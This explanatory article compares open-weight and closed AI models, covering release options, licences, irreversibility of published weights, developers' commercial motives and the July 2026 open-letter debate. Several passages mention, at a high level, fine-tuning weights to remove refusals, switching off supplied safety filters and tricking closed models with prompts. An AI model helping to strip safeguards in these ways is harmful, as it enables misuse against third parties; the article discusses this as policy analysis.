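# Open-Weight and Closed AI Models: Competition, the AI Race and Developers' Incentives

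## What does it mean to release a model openly or keep it closed?

The developer of an open-weight AI model lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets people use the model remotely, usually for a fee. This choice largely determines who can make money from the model and who can still intervene if it proves dangerous. Rivals and governments also watch it closely. When Amazon published the weights of a model named Ergo on 1 December 2026, Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) described the release as part of a contest between American and Chinese companies to supply models that businesses can run on their own hardware.

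### What training produces and how people use it

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of small processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. "Parameter" means nearly the same thing, and news reports use the two words interchangeably. Before training, the weights are more or less random. The developer feeds in text, measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the predictions become useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

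All that spending produces a set of files. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published one of the largest sets, for its model Kimi K3. The programmer Willison (2026) gives its size in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* as 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 terabytes, so it would fit on an ordinary external hard disk.

Running the model is much harder than storing it. Inference, or using a finished model, means loading the weights into the fast memory of many chips and computing a reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, 55 billion out of 1.1 trillion in Ergo's case, but the full set must still be available. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), a study from Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish weights, notes that consumer hardware is unlikely to support large models. Few people can therefore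 run K3, even though anyone may download it.

Most people therefore use a hosted model, which a company runs on servers and offers over the internet. The customer's software sends text to the model and receives a reply through an API (application programming interface), and the host bills for the tokens. Only the developer and its chosen partners can host a closed model, while anyone with the machines can host an open-weight one, as far as the licence permits. Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

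Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it costs far less than the initial training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. The same procedure can remove a model's refusals, so that it helps with malware requests it used to turn down.

Much of a commercial product's protection is also outside the weights. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with web access and content processing, and such systems often include filters that block harmful requests and replies. Someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get these filters. If the developer supplies a filter with the weights, the user can switch it off, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as trivial.

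### The range of release options

"Open" and "closed" are convenient labels for the two halves of a scale. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between them a false dichotomy, and Solaiman divides the scale into six levels. The divisions that matter most for competition are roughly as follows.

The most closed models are used only inside the company that trained them. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists, or may know of it only from a paper, as they did with Gopher, a language model from Google's DeepMind.

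A developer can also limit access to a few vetted users, as Anthropic did in November 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.2, but it has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available only to organisations that pass a verification programme or use it through one of Anthropic's security products. Researchers call this structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as the developer providing capabilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce its policies, monitor users and revoke their access.

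An ordinary API offers the same sort of interface to anyone who pays. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune models, but the training runs through the developer's interface and the customer never receives the altered weights.

Once a developer publishes weights for download, only a licence restricts how recipients may use them. Many developers write their own licences. Moonshot's licence for K3 is unusually specific. It requires any company that sells access to hosted models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve consecutive months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, carries a similar condition and also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue,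 to display the model's name. Amazon charges nothing for Ergo's weights but attaches an acceptable use policy, which lists things that users must not do.

Permissive licences impose few restrictions. Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence, both borrowed from ordinary software, let anyone use, alter and sell the work as long as they pass on the copyright notice and the licence text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence.

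A full release also includes the training data and code. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, published every component of its GPT-J and GPT-Neo models, including the dataset. The BigScience project, which involved more than 1,000 researchers, also released the data and code for its BLOOM model, though BLOOM's licence restricts some uses.

The developer's control shrinks along this scale, and most of the loss comes in a single step, when the weights become downloadable:

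| Release option | Charge for use | Monitor use | Correct or withdraw the model | Stop alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | No outside customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted access for vetted users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid API | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including control over any fine-tuning |
| Weights under a custom licence | Partly: own hosting, plus agreements with large firms | Only on its own servers | No | Only on paper |
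| Weights under a permissive licence | Only for its own hosting and services | Only on its own servers | No | No |
| Weights, data and code | Only for its own hosting and services | Only on its own servers | No | No; others can also retrain from the beginning |

A developer enforces a licence by suing, and it can only sue someone it can find. Moonshot's revenue clause probably works well enough against a cloud company that advertises K3 on its website, but it does nothing to stop a person who fine-tunes the weights on a private server. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

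The "yes" entries are also less absolute than they look. Users trick closed models into harmful answers with cleverly worded prompts, and Solaiman points out that vetted users can share their credentials or screens.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that stops offering a model for download cannot delete the copies people have already made, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as having "no undo button". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says takedowns still do some good, because many casual wrongdoers will not find a model again once Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub removes it. Motivated ones will still get it from another site or from someone who kept a copy. Copies also cross borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

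The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users who prefer the old one, perhaps because of the flaw, will keep it.

For an honest user, this permanence is a large part of the appeal. Closed models have retirement dates. TecAdmin gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest for Claude Fable 5.2, and a business that has built a product on it will eventually have to switch to another model. A clinic with its own copy of a model's weights can keep running the same version for as long as its hardware lasts, and can keep patient data on site.

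Developers lose control of an open-weight model when they publish it, so they have to do their safety work beforehand. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this protected models against harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Moonshot says that it removed cybersecurity data before training K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot's own figures, reported by Metro Libre, the published model solves 81% of the problems on a hard cybersecurity test, a fairly modest reduction from the 90.5% that an unrestricted version solves.

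Keeping weights closed does not guarantee that they stay private. In 2022 Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Someone might also steal weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

### Publishing weights is not publishing the research

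A model's weights reveal rather little about how the developer made it. Solaiman separates three things that a developer can release: access to the model itself, material that helps outsiders judge its risks (documentation of the training data, test results), and material that helps them replicate it (a technical paper, the training code, the settings). A developer can publish any of these without the others. DeepMind, for example, described Gopher in a paper but let nobody use it. Moonshot released more than the weights for K3. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, also lists a detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure.

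Someone who has a model's weights can use the model, fine-tune it and sell services built on it, but does not learn from the weights how to train a better one. A rival lab may therefore gain more from a good paper on training methods than from the weights. Access to a model can still help a rival train its own, though, because the rival can train on the model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

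It also explains a long dispute over the phrase "open source". In software, the term means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, published one for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Very few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the required information about training data. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and presumably hoped for a better result, which makes the finding more credible.

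Companies often call a model open source when its weights are public, even if the licence restricts commercial use, according to *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025). This can benefit them because some laws treat open-source models more leniently. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from certain disclosure and documentation duties, unless the developer charges for the models. Singapore's framework uses a different standard and expects developers to release everything an outsider would need to retrain the model from scratch. Moonshot uses "open weight" in K3's release materials, as Willison notes. Lv's news report still called K3 open source and described its licence as a modified MIT licence, although the licence text had dropped that name.

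### Arms races, race dynamics and externalities

An arms race originally meant a contest in which two states each build weapons because the other is doing so, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Both spend heavily without becoming much safer. In an AI arms race between states, governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, push development and try to hold each other back for fear of falling behind in military or economic power. The phrase is a metaphor when applied to companies, which compete for customers, investment and talented staff. Their competition is visible in the pace of launches. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026.

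Some people object to the phrase "AI race" because most AI is civilian and one side's gain often isn't the other's loss. A hospital in Ohio, for example, loses nothing when a hospital in Chengdu gets a better diagnostic tool. "Race" also suggests a finish line, which nobody has identified. A more practical worry is that using the phrase helps to bring about a race, because officials who believe they are in an arms race will be quicker to waive precautions, and companies that want subsidies or lighter rules have a reason to encourage that belief. Those who keep the phrase answer that armed forces do use AI and that a lead could compound if AI systems help to build their successors. Both sides have a point, and the narrower term "race dynamic" avoids much of the dispute.

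A race dynamic occurs when each competitor speeds up, or spends less on safety, because it expects its rivals to do so. For example, one pizza shop might promise delivery in thirty minutes and another on the same street in twenty-five, and soon both are telling their drivers to hurry. Neither shop ends up gaining customers from the other, but the drivers run more red lights. Each owner would gladly slow down if the other did, but neither is willing to do it first.

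An externality is a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, someone who goes to the office with flu can infect colleagues, and someone who gets vaccinated helps protect them. Publishing weights can have both kinds of effect, neither of which appears in the developer's accounts. A laboratory abroad may adapt the model to a neglected language for free, and a criminal may use the model to write a fraud that harms a stranger.

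### From GPT-2 to December 2026

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. Meta released Llama in 2023, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories initially built on it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). As of December 2026, the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, while Amazon has joined the open-weight developers. On Amazon's own software-engineering test, Amazon (2026) reports scores of 65.4 for Ergo, 58.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 85.3 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5.

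## Why do some developers publish their weights while others sell access?

What a company sells accounts for much of the difference between open and closed developers. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and then gives it away has to get the money back some other way. Nvidia sells chips, Amazon rents out computers and Meta sells advertising, so each can profit from a free model. Anthropic sells little besides the use of its models, so publishing the weights would mean giving away its product. However, several releases since 2025 fit this pattern badly, and companies rarely describe their own motives this way.

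### Selling the chips and the cloud

Two products are complements when people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Running a model takes chips and data centres, and a business that pays nothing for the model has more left to spend on both. A chipmaker therefore benefits from good free models, whoever trains them.

Nvidia is the clearest case of a developer that benefits from open models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) explains that when more models are available for people to run themselves, more people buy chips, and Nvidia depends less on a few large buyers. OpenAI and Anthropic buy many Nvidia chips but want to rely on them less, partly by designing their own. Hospitals and mid-sized software firms won't design chips, and Forlini suggests that users of open models could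 in time become Nvidia's main customers.

Nvidia also trains open models itself, under the name Nemotron. In March 2026 it formed a coalition of companies, including Mistral and Perplexity, to help develop them, and in December it announced the Nemotron 4 family. Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that the first version will appear in early 2027. According to the same report, Nvidia has committed more than $100 billion to its own data-centre and cloud capacity over five years and expects an increasing share of it to support the training of open models. Nvidia gives US technology leadership as the purpose of its December announcement, but a commercial motive is easy to infer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* points out that success for these models could keep Nvidia's chips, and the CUDA software that programmers use to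 run work on them, central to the industry.

Amazon was charging customers to run other companies' open-weight models long before it published one of its own. Its cloud division, AWS, hosts models from many developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, on its Bedrock service. AWSInsider (2025) reported that when OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, AWS, Microsoft and Google all offered them within days. Amazon advertised OpenAI's models as 18 times better value than DeepSeek's R1. Amazon could charge for running all of these models without having paid to train them.

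Amazon did pay to train Ergo, and it stands to gain on chips as well as hosting. In ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026), Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, says Amazon developed Ergo together with its Trainium chips and spent a lot of time making it fast and cheap to run. Trainium chips already ran most of Bedrock's inference in mid-2026, according to TNW's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. Customers who run Ergo on Bedrock use them too, so Amazon does not need Nvidia's chips to run the model.

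Amazon has also kept some advantages for Bedrock. It protects Bedrock customers against intellectual-property claims over Ergo's output and offers them a faster mode that generates up to 2,200 tokens a second instead of roughly 400. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), citing the news site The Decoder, reports that the licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue. If so, a bank can run Ergo wherever it likes, but a large rival cloud provider can't freely resell it.

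Ron Diamant, a vice president at Amazon's chips division, gives a simpler reason in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). He says no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model, "so we decided to plug that hole". This is plausible, though his job suggests that Amazon may also want to increase demand for its chips.

Like Amazon, Alibaba has a shopping business, a cloud business and a chip unit, T-Head. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* describes its Qwen models as the most downloaded open-weight family in the world and reports a target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. A programmer who learns to use a small Qwen model on a laptop is a likely customer for a bigger one on Alibaba's cloud.

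The weakness in this reasoning is that a downloaded model may run on somebody else's machines. If an American cloud hosts a model that Alibaba published, the cloud collects the customers' fees even though Alibaba paid for the training. This worries Nvidia less because so many of those machines contain its chips. Amazon seems to have addressed the problem through its licence, and Alibaba has done so by not publishing the weights of its largest models.

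### Undercutting a rival's paid product

Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising. When it released Llama in 2023, it gave away a weaker model than the ones OpenAI was selling. A customer who can get a decent model for free will pay for a better one only if the difference is worth the price, so the seller has to cut its price or stay well ahead. Both are expensive and leave the seller less to spend on products that might draw people away from Facebook and Instagram. Meta lost little by giving Llama away because it had no paid model to protect. It also avoided having to buy a basic technology from a competitor.

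This account of Meta's motives is an inference. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that advanced AI should not be concentrated among a small number of companies, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports. Those companies are Meta's competitors. For years, both this principle and Meta's commercial interest favored publishing its weights, so nobody outside Meta could easily tell which one motivated it.

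Zuckerberg's principle and the commercial account implied different choices once Meta had stronger models to sell. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its more powerful Muse Wonder models behind its own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). The principle would favour publishing Wonder as well. The commercial account predicts what Meta did, since a free copy of Wonder would undercut Meta's paid product. Safety could be another reason to hold back the strongest model, so Meta's choice supports the commercial account but doesn't prove it.

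Undercutting a rival also requires a free model that customers want. According to *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (AFP, in ETV Bharat, 2026), Llama lagged behind the rest of the industry by 2026, so it can't have put much pressure on the price of anyone's best model.

### Winning developers from behind

A little-known laboratory in Beijing has trouble selling access to a model abroad, however good the model is, because foreign businesses may not want to send it their data and already have accounts with other providers. Publishing the weights removes much of this difficulty. A programmer can try the model without signing up for anything, and a cautious business can rent it from a cloud provider it already uses. For example, an American company can run Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on Bedrock and deal only with Amazon.

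A laboratory that publishes its weights can sell its own hosting to people who like the model. Outsiders also write software that works with the model and report its faults for free. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is another source of income, because large hosts must reach an agreement with the company.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have won developers. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, cites a tracker of OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models. Models from Chinese laboratories produced 75% of the tokens there over a fortnight in late 2026, against 17% for American ones. The same report cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which American models had 81% of the market for app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. The two figures are compatible because OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers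 comparing prices, while people downloading a chatbot to their phones pick a name they have heard of. The OpenRouter share also includes closed Chinese models, so it overstates what openness alone achieved.

Amazon was behind too. Peter DeSantis, who runs its AI models and chips, admitted that Amazon "did go quiet for a little while" and needed time to retool. Its earlier Nova models were available only through AWS and had not become popular. A developer in that position loses far fewer sales by publishing its weights than one whose closed model already has millions of paying users, so the case for openness should weaken as a company catches up.

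### Customers who need to run the model themselves

Some customers, such as hospitals and armies, have to keep their data on their own machines. Others could use a hosted model but fear losing access to it. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to TNW, Anthropic had no practical way to sort the customers of a shared service by nationality, so it shut down both models everywhere for nearly three weeks.

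The French company Mistral has built much of its business on such customers. It started in 2023 and published its first model that year under the Apache 2.0 licence, though it has since offered some larger models only through its API or by contract. Customers can pay Mistral to install a model on their own machines, adapt it to their data and maintain it. Red Hat has long made money in a similar way from Linux, a free operating system.

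Such a business doesn't strictly require public weights, because a developer can give a hospital a private copy under a contract that forbids sharing it. But publishing lets the hospital try the model before talking to a salesman, and find another supplier if the first one fails or raises its prices. A small company competing with Google and Microsoft probably needs to offer that reassurance more than they do.

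Amazon makes a similar offer. In Fortune (2026), its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, describes demand from healthcare, government and humanitarian organisations that want to know what data went into a model. Open weights alone rarely meet this demand, though they give customers control. That control is limited, since a business that owns a copy of a Chinese model must still stop using it if the law requires it to. DeSantis says AWS customers are worried about this.

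### Why others sell access

Companies that keep their weights closed have a more familiar business. They train a model at great expense and charge for its use. This is harder with an open-weight model because other hosts can sell access to the same model without having paid to train it.

Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run. If only the developer can sell it, it might charge $3 per million tokens and recover the training cost after 150 trillion tokens. If the developer publishes the weights, another host with the same running costs can charge $1.10 and still make a profit. The developer must then charge about the same to keep its customers. At 10 cents of profit per million tokens, it needs to sell 3,000 trillion tokens to break even, and by then the model will be obsolete.

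Price competition over Kimi K3 has been weaker than in this example. Most of the hosts that Willison found were charging the same price as Moonshot. This may be partly because the licence requires larger hosts to get Moonshot's agreement, and partly because machines that can run such a large model are scarce. A restrictive licence can evidently help a developer that publishes its weights keep part of the revenue, though it gives weaker protection than being the only seller.

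Selling access has worked very well for the companies with the best models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and that businesses keep paying its premium prices. Much of this is due to the quality of its models, but if Anthropic had published their weights, Amazon and Microsoft could have sold access to the same models for less.

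Closed developers also want to prevent copying. A competitor with the weights could fine-tune the model, rename it and have a product within days. Keeping the weights private stops this, though it doesn't stop distillation.

The remaining reason to sell access is control over misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both make this argument, but it is hard to separate from the commercial reasons because the accounts that let a company ban people who misuse a model also let it charge customers. A company giving up sales would be better evidence of a safety motive. Anthropic gives up some sales by limiting Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, since other customers would presumably pay for it too. This example isn't conclusive, though, because selling an exclusive product to large security customers can also be good business.

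### How companies have answered one another

Companies watch each other's releases, and several announcements since 2025 look like responses to a rival's. Dates help to check this. Training takes weeks or months, so a company can't design and train a large new model within two weeks of a rival's launch, but it can decide in that time to publish one it already has.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing models, as EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* reports. In August, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its product lead, Dmitry Pimenov, spoke of helping developers large and small. ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025) describes the release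 as an effort to compete with Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. The dates support that, since seven months is long enough to train two fairly small models, and Altman's remark shows he was reconsidering open-sourcing when R1 appeared. R1 may not have been the only cause, because Llama and Qwen had been attracting developers for longer.

OpenAI gave up rather little by releasing the weights. The larger model, which ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller paid models, and OpenAI has continued to sell its strongest models only as a service. The release let OpenAI reach AWS customers for the first time; it had previously relied mainly on Microsoft's cloud.

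Meta moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, Ferra.ru's *ИИ-модели Meta откажутся от открытого исходного кода* relayed reports that Meta's next model, codenamed Avocado, might be closed. Zuckerberg had already said that Meta would not open everything it made. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, probably because Llama had fallen behind and Meta wanted to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, as the AFP report suggests. It could not have been responding to Kimi K3, which came out three months later.

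Meta then returned to open weights. In August, a few weeks after K3 appeared, it published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Meta could not have trained Glimmer in response to K3 in so short a time, though K3 may have affected when and how Meta released it. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October and published comparisons with Chinese models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, called it "the most capable US open-weight model to date". It scored 76.4 on one coding test, compared with 85 for K3, but scored higher on a test of choosing and using software tools.

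On 12 October, three days before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta announced the closed Wonder models, so it gave Spark away just after Spark had been surpassed by its own newer models. Meta says it gave the open version extra safety training, because people can alter it and run it outside Meta's services, and that the model met its criteria for release. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) lists seven API platforms that offer the model, including Together AI and Fireworks AI. Meta thus put pressure on its Chinese rivals' prices while keeping a better product to sell.

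Alibaba kept to the same arrangement as a year earlier when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without publishing the weights. It had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, as The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reported at the time. The Qwen4-Max decision was therefore not a Chinese retreat from openness or a reaction to Moonshot, which had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro shortly before. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), Alibaba promises in its press release to publish smaller open-weight Qwen4 models soon, but gives no names, sizes, licence or date.

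Alibaba and Moonshot, both Chinese companies, had models of about the same strength in the same month, but only Moonshot published its weights. On one software-engineering test, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 75.5, according to Alibaba's own unverified results. Neither capability nor nationality can therefore explain the difference. Alibaba runs a large cloud, while Moonshot had run short of computing capacity in July. Because Alibaba can serve a great many customers itself, it has less need of other hosts and more business to lose to them, though this is an inference. Alibaba also announced stronger safeguards against cybercrime for Qwen4-Max, which are easier to maintain on its own servers.

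A closed model can be cheaper to use than an open-weight one. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for its closed Qwen4-Max. Moonshot's launch price for the open-weight K3 was twice as high for input and more than three times as high for output.

Amazon changed its mind within a year. In December 2025, Amazon (2025) announced a new set of Nova models and Nova Forge, a service that lets customers add their own data during training. Amazon called this "open training", though customers still accessed Nova through AWS. By July 2026, Vogels was talking publicly about customers moving to cheaper open models, and Ergo came out on 1 December 2026. DeSantis said customers wanted American open-weight models because they were unsure whether foreign ones were secure and whether they could keep using them.

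By Amazon's own account, then, Ergo is a response to Chinese models. In November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended limiting new uses of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive systems, Anews reports. The recommendation came too late to have prompted Ergo's training, but Amazon's sales staff could cite it when selling the model.

### The July 2026 letter

The companies' public arguments are easiest to compare in two documents from July 2026. Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3, and US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter against restricting open weights. PPC Land (2026) counted 77 signatories by 27 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 by 2 August, and adds that Microsoft shepherded the letter and that OpenAI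 signed late.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins by noting that open-source software now supports most of the internet, and calls for AI to develop in a similar way. The signatories make an economic case first. They argue that open weights let a small business or university build on an advanced model without training one, and use a cheap model for easy work. Open weights also create competition among developers, cloud providers and chipmakers, and protect customers from depending on a single supplier.

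The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace. They answer that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outsiders can examine an open model and repair its faults, whereas a closed one may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The letter also defends distillation as a widely used technique, but accepts targeted legal action against "unlawful efforts" to extract value from closed models.

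The letter's requests are modest. The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They don't promise to publish any weights themselves. The letter doesn't mention China, although the proposed restrictions concerned Chinese models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He denies that the company has ever advocated a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models would achieve little, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He adds that such a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, but says this "has never been my goal".

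Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. He points out that such a government might train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to the army, so whether Chinese companies publish weights hardly matters to this threat. His second fear is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models won't behave as intended. He thinks open weights may be riskier in these cases, since nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them.

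He proposes that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He would also require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities.

Amodei accepts much of what the letter says about competition and customers but disagrees about defence. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting a population takes years even in the best case.

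### Does interest explain position?

The table sets some of the parties' positions beside what they sell. The last column is an inference from their businesses.

| Company | What it sells | Position in July 2026 | What it could lose if governments restricted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips and the software for them | Led the letter | Customers who run models on their own machines |
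| Microsoft | Cloud hosting, including other companies' open models | Led the letter | Hosting revenue |
| Amazon | Cloud hosting and its own chips | Signed | Hosting revenue |
| Meta | Advertising; use of its closed models | Signed | Freedom to publish its own weights |
| Replit | Programming tools built on other companies' models | Signed | Cheap suppliers |
| Mistral | Models and help with running them | Signed | A main selling point |
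| Google | Use of closed models; cloud hosting | Signed later | Some hosting revenue, but also some competitors |
| OpenAI | Use of closed models | Signed later | Little, and it would lose some competitors |
| Anthropic | Use of closed models | Did not sign; opposed a ban | Little, and it would lose some competitors |

Most of the signatories had a commercial interest in the position they took. Six of the seven API platforms that later offered Meta's open model had signed the letter. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, was direct about this interest when he told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". But some signatories had nothing to sell. Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI have long supported openness.

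It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed the letter. Both depend on selling closed models, as Axios points out, and a restriction on cheap Chinese alternatives would have helped them. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models a company may offer. OpenAI had needed to work very closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic's models. The letter also committed OpenAI to nothing, and refusing to sign would have drawn criticism from developers who buy its services. These explanations are plausible but weak, because a company's interest could also have explained a decision not to sign.

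Anthropic and OpenAI sell nearly the same product but took different positions, so something other than the product, possibly conviction, must explain the difference. Amodei says he raised the same concerns in an essay six months earlier, so he probably did not invent them in response to Kimi K3. But Anthropic was already selling closed models then, so the essay does not rule out a commercial motive. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had already published gpt-oss, while Anthropic had no open-weight model to defend.

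Two of Amodei's three measures would also help his company, Anthropic. Controls on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese laboratories that undercut its prices. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but it would probably be harder for developers of open-weight models, who would need to show that a model is safe even after users remove its safeguards.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that Anthropic's complaint about China concerns which state has the capability and "is not a safety argument", because Anthropic sells its models to the US government and military contractors. This is a fair objection to Amodei's first fear, which he presents as a matter of national security, but it doesn't address his second, which applies to open weights from any country. The firm also finds it odd that an industry accused of training on pirated books complains when others train on its outputs.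 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such copyright case.

TNW compares the letter with Anthropic's response when the government restricted the company's models in June. Anthropic protested that other models had the same capability, so the order took it away only from people who follow the rules. The letter's signatories said much the same about open weights in July. The similarity is less damaging to Anthropic than it sounds, because Amodei uses the same argument against a ban. He and the signatories disagree about testing before release and about who gains from wide access.

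Neither document includes measurements on that last point. The companies that sell hosting and chips assert that wide access helps defenders, and the company that sells closed models thinks it may well help attackers. Each belief is convenient for those who hold it, which doesn't make it false but is a good reason to look for evidence from someone else. Commercial interest seems to explain well who organised the campaign and which arguments each side put first. It explains much less well why OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions, and it doesn't show which of them is right about viruses.

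### Has open release made money?

Publishing weights has made money for the companies that charge to run open-weight models and for the suppliers that sell those companies chips. It is much less clear whether the developers earn back what they spend on training.

Paid token volume on OpenRouter increased 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, according to UA.News, but spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price per token fell by 83%. These figures don't separate open-weight models from closed ones or show who kept the money. When a customer buys Kimi tokens from Together AI, the payment goes to Together AI, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, receives a share only if its licence requires an agreement.

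Moonshot has the best direct evidence of demand, because it had to turn away new subscribers three days after launching K3. People evidently wanted to pay the developer even though the model was going to be available elsewhere. That shows Moonshot has revenue, but it doesn't show whether the revenue covers the cost of training K3 and its successor.

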